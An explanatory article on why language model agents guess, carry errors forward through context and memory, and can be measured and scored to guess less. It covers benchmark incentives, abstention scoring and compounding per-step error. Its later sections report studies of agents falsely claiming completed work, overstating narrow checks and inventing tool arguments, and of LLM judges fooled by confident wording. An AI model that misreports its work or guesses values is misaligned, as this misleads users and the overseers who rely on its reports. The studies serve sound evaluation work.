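# How language model agents guess, carry errors forward through context and memory, and can be made to do so less

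## How a language model makes decisions in sequence

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Companies first sold these models as chatbots, which answer questions, and now also run them as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by searching files, editing code, sending messages or booking appointments. Sooner or later, an agent lacks a fact it needs. It can look the fact up, ask someone, stop, or make a plausible guess. A wrong guess can affect later decisions, because the agent reads its own earlier output before each new decision and may also save that output in notes for later tasks.

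### From probabilities to text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. The lecture notes by Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), *Text Generation*, reduce the rest to a loop: start with some text, choose a token according to those probabilities, append it, and repeat with the longer text. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, in which each factor depends on everything before it:

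P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The rule for choosing a token is separate from the model. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature flattens or sharpens them before the draw. Suppose the text ends "The client's time zone is" and the model gives 50% to "Eastern", 20% to "Pacific", 5% to "unknown" and the rest to other words. Greedy decoding produces "Eastern" every time, and sampling produces it in about half of all runs. The sentence reads the same whichever method chose "Eastern", and it doesn't show that the word had a 50% probability.

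The loop has no separate state for having no answer, so "unknown" is just one more possible continuation. How often a model produces it depends on training, which tends to favour guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Any one of those dates, read alone, looks like something the model had learned, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

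### The context window

A model's context window is the text it can read when it produces its next output. Developers measure it in tokens. According to *Context windows*, a documentation page for Anthropic's Claude models, everything in the request counts towards it: the standing instructions, every message so far, documents and images, descriptions of the tools the model may use, and the results those tools have returned. The reply being written also counts, and becomes part of the input for the next turn. Anthropic's newest models have context windows of a million tokens, and some of its older ones have 200,000.

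Training sets the model's parameters, which stay fixed while it works. Details of the current task, such as what a client wrote this morning, can reach the model only through its context window.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning does not always stay in the context window. On some earlier Claude models, Anthropic's servers delete it after the user sends a new message and keep only the answer. If the model expressed a doubt only in its reasoning ("probably Eastern, but I have not checked"), it will not see that doubt on the next turn. For newer models, the servers keep the reasoning by default.

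### The agent loop

An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt containing the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. The model either writes a final reply or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the request and the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. The loop repeats until the model writes a final reply, which may take hundreds of calls.

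Researchers call the software around the model a harness. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of work on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) include the control loop, tools, memory and retry logic in the harness. They argue that the harness often limits the length of the tasks an agent can finish. A step is one decision by the agent and the result the environment returns. A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps in one attempt at a task.

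In Codex, each new prompt begins with the previous one, unchanged. Bolin explains that this saves computation because the servers can reuse work already done on the shared opening. Even when a user changes a setting halfway through, Codex usually appends a message about the change rather than editing the earlier text. Because the earlier text is kept, a wrong statement at step 4 is still in the prompt, word for word, at step 40, unless the conversation has outgrown a set limit and Codex has replaced the history with a shorter version. This procedure, called compaction, may keep the wrong statement or drop correct ones.

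An agent also changes things outside its own text. Bolin points out that the main product of a coding agent is often the code on the user's machine, while the closing message ("I added the file you asked for") is a statement about that code. We can therefore distinguish the record, which is what the agent's history contains about events, from the world, which is the actual state of the files, databases and calendars it acted on. The model's only access to the world is through the record, and the two can differ without any error message.

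### Memory outside the window

When a task ends, the contents of its context window are lost. To carry anything over, the harness needs external memory, which consists of notes, records or rules that it stores elsewhere and puts back into the context in later tasks. These are often ordinary text files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a tool that lets the model create, read, update and delete files in a directory that persists between sessions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness loads the start of the model's own notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, at the beginning of every session.

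A stored note affects a model only when it is back in the context window, where the model reads it like any other text. Chen and colleagues distinguish the number of steps a task needs, the number of tokens a model can read at once, and whether information survives from one session to the next. These can vary independently, so a model with a million-token window may still keep nothing between sessions. Whether information survives matters for errors because a mistake in the context normally lasts as long as the task, while a mistake in memory lasts until someone finds it. A note also tends to be shorter than the conversation it came from, so it can easily leave out the grounds for a belief.

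### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported but presented as fact. In an agent, the term also covers an action based on such a statement.

Researchers have never settled on one meaning of "hallucination". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. With chatbots it came to mean, roughly, fluent text that gets the facts wrong. The paper illustrates the confusion with a model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher may call that a hallucination,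 but someone testing general knowledge probably would not.

Some people think the word "hallucination" is now used too broadly to be useful. *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*, a page on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, quotes Mike Caulfield's complaint that the word once meant material made up out of nothing and now means any error or imperfect summary. Willison had met this objection in December 2024, after he used the word for a Google search summary that announced a nonexistent sequel to the film *Encanto*. Readers pointed out that the model had accurately summarised a fan-fiction site. He agreed that this was not a classic hallucination by the model, but still applied the word to the whole system, which had given the user false information. That seems the right way to look at agents too, since an agent may follow an incorrect note as faithfully as that model followed the fan site.

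Papers also differ on whether confidence is part of the definition of hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. All but one thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had. Anyone comparing two published hallucination rates should therefore first check whether each counts a hedged wrong answer, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1987".

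Liu and colleagues propose that every test specify its reference world, meaning whatever determines what is true (a document, a database, the current state of a web page), along with what the model could see of it and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output contains a hallucination if it makes at least one claim that is false by that reference. In one of their examples, an agent must press "Submit" on a payment form that has only a "Confirm Payment" button and a cancel button, and it tries to click a submit button that doesn't exist. This agent has a false belief about the page, whereas one that sees the page correctly but picks a poor plan has made a planning error. Liu and colleagues also want to exclude cases where a model is unsure but has learned to sound certain. Their formal criterion can't do this because it covers only whether the claims are true, not why the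 model made them. The exclusion would matter little to an agent's user, since the false claim does the same damage either way.

Research on hallucination in agents has mostly shifted from studying sentences to studying actions. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, treats hallucination as fabricated or misjudged behaviour at any stage of an agent's work. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts an action as hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history so far or what the agent currently observes, and treats such actions as a subset of wrong ones. In one of its cases, an agent asks a colleague to approve deleting some repositories. The colleague asks a question the task never covered, and the agent answers "1-2 weeks", a figure with no basis in anything it had read. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on office software, uses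 the term "parameter hallucination" for a similar error, in which the agent presents an invented ID, name, timestamp or web address as true.

### Not knowing, being wrong, and being wrong with confidence

A model that doesn't know an answer can abstain, which means declining to answer or act, for example by saying "I don't know" or asking a question. A table in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models from that year on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The models had similar accuracy, with o4-mini answering 24% of the questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. Of the questions each model did answer, o4-mini got about a quarter right and gpt-5-thinking-mini nearly half.

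A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the relevant knowledge. Kim and colleagues test for this by rephrasing the question, without adding hints, or by changing the instructions or the decoding settings. If any version produces the right answer, the knowledge was accessible and the model misapplied it. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. About ten rephrasings give fairly stable labels, though another could still produce the right answer after ten have failed. A better prompt may fix misapplied knowledge, but missing knowledge has to come from outside the model.

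The word "confidence" can mean two things. Kim and colleagues call an answer confident if its wording expresses no doubt. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) instead measure certainty with a score computed for the model's answer, such as the probability of its tokens. A model can have low certainty by that measure and still express no doubt in its wording. Simhi and colleagues also found that models made errors with high certainty even though they could produce the right answer, at rates from 9% to 43%. They used open models of seven to nine billion parameters, which are small and by now old, so the rates may not carry over to current models. Still, the result is a reason not to treat certainty as a sign of knowledge.

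Calibration is the match between a model's confidence, stated or measured, and how often it is right. The usual comparison, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician Philip Dawid, is a weather forecaster. She is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain, on about 80% of the days she gives an 80% chance, and so on. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy.

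Calibration can also change during training. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after the initial training on text and worse after the later reinforcement learning. A builder who wants an agent to stop below some confidence level needs to know that the agent's confidence matches how often it is right. Even then, Liu and colleagues point out, an agent that rightly reports being unsure has avoided a false statement but has not finished the task.

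### An invented example: the client's time zone

In an invented example, a consultant in London has an agent that manages her calendar. One January she tells it to arrange a call with a client, Dana Reyes, at ten in the morning Reyes's time. Their correspondence doesn't mention a time zone. Reyes's email signature has a New York phone number, so the agent assumes she is on Eastern time and books the call for 15:00 in London. But Reyes kept her number when she moved to Denver, so the call will be at eight in the morning her time. The calendar returns a success message, and the agent saves a note: "Dana Reyes: Eastern time, prefers 10:00."

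Over the next few days, the consultant opens three new sessions and in each one asks for another meeting with Reyes at her usual hour. Each time, the harness loads the notes and the agent books 15:00. Four appointments are now two hours too early, and the first call has not yet taken place.

The phone number was weak evidence, but the note keeps only the conclusion and drops both the evidence and the doubt. The calendar's success message confirmed only that an appointment existed. The three later bookings are faithful to everything in the agent's context. A test of faithfulness to context, like that of Zhang and colleagues, could flag the original guess but would have little basis for flagging these bookings. They are still hallucinated actions under the wider definition, because they rest on an unsupported statement presented as known. If Reyes had still lived in New York, all four bookings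 would have been right, and a test that checked only the calendar would have given the agent a perfect score even though it had guessed.

The agent could have prevented the error by searching older messages for a clue or asking Reyes before it guessed. Asking takes a message and perhaps half a day, and an agent that asks about everything isn't very helpful, so whether to ask depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

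The mistake could also have been stopped in the context or the memory. If the note had read "Eastern assumed from phone number, not confirmed", the agent would at least have had a reason to check in later sessions. Once the mistake is discovered, the four appointments have to be moved to the right hour, and the note has to be corrected separately so that it doesn't cause the same mistake in the next booking.

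Finally, the harness could have compared several attempts at the first booking before carrying any of them out. If some used Eastern time, one used Mountain time and another drafted a question to Reyes, the disagreement would have pointed to the missing fact. This works only if the attempts differ. Greedy decoding would tend to repeat the same choice, and the phone number might bias every sampled attempt towards New York. The comparison also has to happen before the agent saves its note, because any later attempt begins by reading "Eastern time".

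## Testing whether a model answers when it does not know, and why it does

The calendar agent could have asked Reyes which time zone she was in, but it guessed. A builder would want to know how often a model guesses like this before giving it access to a calendar. Ordinary accuracy scores don't help much, because a lucky guess scores the same as a known answer. Knowing why models guess is useful too, because it suggests which questions will lead them to guess.

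Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the most developed explanation in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* paper that revises their 2025 preprint. They argue that pretraining, initial training on a large body of text, leads a model to produce false statements even if the text contains none. Later training could remove these errors, but developers judge their models with tests that reward guessing.

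### Why pretraining produces errors

During pretraining, a developer adjusts the model until it gives high probability to a very large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model would produce some false statements even if that collection contained none. They compare producing valid text with the easier task of telling valid text from invalid text. If a model can't do the easier task for some kind of fact, it can't reliably produce that kind of fact either.

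The proof divides all plausible texts into valid texts V and errors E. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in E. Now imagine a sorting test. Half of its items come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and the other half are errors drawn at random from E. To use the language model as a sorter, look up the probability it gives to each item, and label the item valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Write err_iiv ("is it valid") for the share of items that the sorter labels wrongly. Then:

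err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives to the same texts.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways a sorter can fail. The first is accepting a falsehood. Each falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test, but the sorter accepts it only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces it at least twice as often as it appears in the test. The second is rejecting a valid text because the model gave it a probability of 1/|E| or less. A calibrated model puts as much total probability on texts below this threshold as the training distribution does. Valid texts can account for little of that total, since each holds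 at most 1/|E|, and the rest falls on errors.

Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in the training text and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects them all, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is ½. If "I don't know" is not counted, there is one valid answer, and the bound comes to 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

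Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound for arbitrary facts like birthdays, which follow no pattern. After pretraining, the hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from an estimator by Alan Turing. If a fifth of the insects a naturalist has caught belong to species she has caught only once, then about a fifth of her next catch will probably belong to species she has never seen. In the same way, the share of facts that appear once indicates how many facts the training text has missed.

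The full bound also subtracts some correction terms, the largest of which is usually (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. This term is about 12 percentage points with a million examples and about half a point with a billion, so the simple version holds only for very large training sets. The bound is zero for country capitals, which appear repeatedly in training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

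Invented references fit the theory less well. Authors and publishers mention the same paper in many places, so few references should appear only once, yet models often make them up. Kalai and colleagues instead attribute this to neural networks storing titles less reliably than databases do. They explain letter-counting errors in a similar way. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 across ten trials. The model reads tokens such as "EEP" rather than letters, and DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts correctly. These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory hard to refute, because any error on a common fact can be attributed to a weakness of the model.

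The bound applies only to calibrated models. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though it would predict text very poorly. So pretraining doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product, and the theory needs another explanation for why models still guess after later training.

### How grading rewards a guess

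Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, lower than the 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors. SWE-bench, which tests repairs to software, gives an admission of failure the same score as a broken repair.

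Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so the incentive to guess can reach the model indirectly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a more direct route, in which the model is trained on a benchmark's questions. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts one question several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. If seven attempts at a maths problem end in "I don't know" and the eighth is a lucky guess, training will favour guessing over abstaining. The paper connects this to Yin's finding that training on school maths problems carried over into hallucinated tool use. If that holds widely, an agent could learn to guess from exercises that involve no tools.

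A rerun of the SimpleQA comparison between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini shows how much abstaining can lower a model's standing on a leaderboard. With no added instruction, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of questions, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. Kalai and colleagues then added an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit. Abstentions fell to 1.5%, right answers rose to 21.8% and wrong answers rose to 76.7%. For every hundred questions, the model answered about 62 more but got only about 6 more right, so most of its abstentions had been sensible. Yet when it stopped abstaining on most questions, it overtook o4-mini, which got 20.2% right under the same instruction.

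### A scoring rule with a threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for errors and to say so in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold that the tester chooses. The expected score of an answer that has probability p of being right is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering pays only if this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and cancelling the term pt on both sides leaves p > t. For t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, which beats abstaining. At 60% it loses 0.6. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula. The *Nature* paper has 3.)

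| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score at 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school examinations. Telling the model the penalty is newer, and lets it guess freely when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. An agent that gave "Eastern" a 50% chance of being right would expect to lose a point by answering at t = 0.75, so it should ask.

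To test the proposal, Kalai and colleagues applied a simple remedy for hallucination to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. The model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Without the rule in the prompt, the remedy cut errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models (for GPT-5, from 49% to 42%), so a developer who watches accuracy would reject it. With the rule in the prompt, the remedy raised every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. The gain at zero penalty is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had to use a different remedy there, one that picks the better of two answers and never abstains.

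Stating the penalty for errors in the prompt also helped by itself. With a one-point penalty, GPT-5 scored 0.05 if the prompt didn't mention it and 0.18 if it did. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, and would have done better by abstaining on every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. A builder can reasonably include how serious errors are in an agent's instructions, but shouldn't rely on the agent to act on that correctly.

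### Objections to the incentive account

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the account altogether. It argues that a model only computes the next token and never chooses whether to answer, so incentives can change the style of its output but can't stop it from generating. This is a fair description of the mechanism, but training does affect how often a model produces "I don't know", as the gap between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini shows. That is the difference users care about, even if one could call it a difference in style.

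Another complaint, made in the theoretical paper *Innovation* (2026), is that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala has no notion of truth. It defines a fact as any statement the training distribution can produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. This complaint applies less to the later theorems, which let us separate valid texts from errors by any standard, as long as the training text contains only valid ones. Real training text contains many mistakes. Kalai and colleagues expect these to raise the error rate further, which seems right, but the proofs don't cover that case.

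It is also unclear how much of the guessing comes from incentives and how much from ignorance. Kalai and colleagues name both but don't test them separately. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) has a design for separating them, which compares requests about obscure but real material with requests that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but an honest reply looks different in the two cases, so ignorance alone wouldn't explain a difference in its behavior.

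Human ratings are another source of pressure besides benchmarks. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that developers also train models on these ratings, and that people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Rescoring every benchmark would not change this. The paper also describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. That proof counts any mismatch with a correct answer as a hallucination, whereas Kalai and colleagues count an abstention as valid, so the two results don't really conflict.

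Finally, a guess is sometimes worth having. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models, argues that models should never make up facts but that attempts that might fail are useful in other work, such as coding a new feature. An agent can run its code to see whether it works, but a wrong guess about a client's time zone may go unnoticed until someone misses a call. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that always states one is somewhat artificial.

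### What the model registers internally

A scoring rule can help only if something in the model distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't, and there is decent evidence that something does. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) looked for the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing "features", patterns of internal activity that match recognisable concepts. When someone asked the model a question, features for "can't answer" were active by default. If the question named a familiar person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppressed the "can't answer" features and the model answered. For Michael Batkin, a made-up name, the "can't answer" features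 stayed active and the model declined. When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features, the model invented a sport for Batkin.

The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI scientist, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default, although the model didn't have the fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku is an old model, and newer ones may work differently, but the finding suggests that a test using only invented names will be too easy. Questions that pair familiar names with obscure details should catch more guesses.

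### Building the test

Most builders can't read a commercial model's internal features, so they have to test its behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) mixes questions about invented things, events after the training data ends, obscure facts, and information left out of the prompt. An agent with web search can look up recent events, so questions about them test whether it searches. Questions about information left out of the prompt are closer to what goes wrong in office work.

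The test also needs questions that the model should answer, because otherwise a model that declines everything gets a perfect result. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of facts, GPT-5-Mini declined 49.67% of the questions and GPT-oss-20B declined 55.93%. *AbstentionBench* (2025) includes both questions that the model should answer and questions that it should decline. It counts any reply that avoids a direct answer as an abstention, including caveats and partial answers as well as a plain "I don't know".

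Benchmarks need to report accuracy and abstention separately. In *KGHaluBench*, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both matched the facts 38.80% of the time, but Llama hallucinated in 30.00% of cases and Gemma in 58.67%, because Llama abstained more often. Calibration error, which some benchmarks report, can't replace these figures. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has zero calibration error.

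A builder can test an agent by taking a task that the agent completes reliably and deleting one necessary detail. In one version, the detail is still somewhere the agent can look, such as an old email, and the agent should find it. In another, only the user knows the detail, and the agent should ask. The test also includes the complete task, to show whether the agent asks unnecessarily. The builder should then read the log of tool calls and count any value that has no source in the agent's context as a guess, even if it happens to be right. The test needs more than a few runs, because an agent that never guesses in 20 runs could still have a true guessing rate of about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

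### AA-Omniscience and its denominator

The best-known current test of guessing is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis. Software wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models answer without tools or documents. The prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer (example in *Beyond Confidence*, 2026). Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the reference answer is 24.8, for instance, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

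The test's "hallucination rate" is:

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator is thus every question the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, gives a rate of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort. (Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.) An October post by the firm, "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...", gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. Its November post, "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", gives 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort.

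The last figure means that when GPT-6.2 Astra didn't produce the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time, and otherwise abstained or was partially right. It isn't the share of all its answers that were wrong, so a model that knows a lot can have a high rate and still make few errors overall. A model can also have a fairly low rate and get few questions right, as Claude 4.5 Haiku did in the 2025 results, with a rate of 26% and only 16% of the questions answered correctly.

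The firm's net score subtracts the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones, which is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5. Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, or roughly 69% of those it did not get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that second rate is 11%, which together with its net score of 54 implies that it got about 59% of all questions right and only 5% wrong. Despite its lower accuracy, Gemini 4 Carbon's record looks like the better standard for an agent that acts without supervision, though the two models ran at different effort settings.

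The net score also has a flaw, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 in 2025. Scores from the first version can't be compared with those from v1.1, because the firm removed questions that had become too easy. The test also allows no tools, so it can't show whether a model would look something up if it could.

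### Guessed arguments in an agent

A model can say "I don't know" in a chat and the conversation continues, but the same reply from an agent stops its loop. A tool's description usually lists some arguments as required. If a calendar tool requires a time zone, the software will reject a call without one, and the easiest way for the model to continue is to supply a plausible value. Unless the developer has added an "unknown" option, the model can't make a valid call that shows it doesn't know the time zone.

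To abstain, the model has to write to the user, who may not be available, instead of making a tool call. If a benchmark checks only the final state of a database, stopping to ask scores zero, just as a wrong booking does. So the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe for questions applies at each step where the agent lacks a detail. One would expect this to lead to the invented IDs and timestamps that *Agent-Diff* calls parameter hallucinations.

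### Reports of work that did not happen

An agent also has to write something when it finishes, and it may report success even when it has failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this "false success". In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686. The database has no record of either, but nobody investigates because the conversation looks finished.

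Advani examined 9,876 trajectories from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service, with models from eight families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. Of these failures, 616 (36%, or about 6% of all runs) ended with a false claim of success, 753 (44%) ended with an honest admission or a handover, and the rest were ambiguous. False claims of success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and about 47% in retail. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, whose written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

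To label the failures, Advani searched the closing messages for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I'm unable to". This method is crude, because an agent that truthfully reports a refund but misses another part of the task could count as a false success. But when he checked 200 cases by hand, the human labels matched the automatic ones in 91.5% of them.

He also used AppWorld, a set of tasks with personal apps, where agents record "success" or "fail" in a database, so no one has to interpret their wording. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o, and the figure covers only two of the four agent designs. Advani left out the other two because they always recorded "success" when they finished, so the software around the model in effect gave it no way to report failure.

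In tau2-bench's telecom tasks, false success fell to 3% of failures. The simulated customer in these tasks can check the state of the device, so a false claim is easier to expose. Advani does not call this the cause, because he had only one such setting and 15 cases, but the drop is consistent with the idea that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the result.

Asking another language model to read the transcript did not work well. Advani tried five models as judges with several prompts, and measured how often a judge rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one. Chance is 50%, and the best judge reached 64%. Giving judges the full task specification didn't help. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence that the agent had done the work. A simple statistical classifier trained on the text of the trajectories reached 83%.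 If reviewers checked the 10% of runs that each method rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. Half of the classifier's flags would be false alarms, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and applied it to retail, or the reverse. Stronger judges now exist and might do better.

Coding and review agents make similar claims. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on incomplete runs either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents were also more likely to miss planted defects in the runs where they made false claims.

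Agents base some false reports on real but limited checks. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found 235 claims that overstated what the work had achieved, 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it collected. In one case, an agent had to create the same database indexes for new, rebuilt and recovered tables. After two tests passed, the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but under one condition its code returned before ensuring that the indexes existed. The evidence it had seen supported a narrower claim than the one it made. In 56 of the claims, agents treated an intermediate result like this as proof that the whole feature worked.

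Advani recommends using lightweight classifiers to decide which runs a person should review, and comparing the agent's claims directly with the environment when the stakes are high. Examples include querying the payments database to verify a refund, or checking the log to see which files the agent opened during a code review.

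## Measuring how errors accumulate over many steps

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a hundred-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time. This assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at later steps. In practice, an agent may detect and correct a mistake, or the mistake may make further ones more likely. Developers need to know which happens, because a model that is weak at single steps needs a different fix from one that follows its own earlier errors.

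### From per-step accuracy to horizon length

Let p be the probability that a step is right. If p never changes, errors are independent and the agent can't recover from a mistake, the probability of completing n steps is p multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for the horizon length H, the number of steps at which the success rate has fallen to s:

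p^H = s, so H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this gives −0.693/−0.01005, or about 69 steps. Raising p to 0.999 gives 693.

| Per-step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

Researchers usually quote the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time, which is a lenient standard. A user who needs 99% of tasks to succeed can give the agent with the 693-step horizon tasks of only about ten steps.

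When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% looks trivial on a test of short questions, but it extends the horizon from 69 steps to 138. Sinha and colleagues call this the "illusion of diminishing returns" in their paper's title. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reports a related figure called a time horizon. It is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR found in 2025 that this length was doubling every seven months. Under the formula, ever smaller gains in per-step accuracy are enough to produce such growth.

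### LeCun's argument and its assumptions

In a 2023 debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun drew a pessimistic conclusion from the same formula, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models produce text one token at a time. If every token has a fixed chance of taking the reply away from any correct answer, and the model can't recover, the chance of a correct reply falls exponentially with its length. At 99% accuracy per token, a 500-token reply would be correct less than 1% of the time. Language models often write correct replies of that length, so either their accuracy per token is far higher or one of the assumptions is false.

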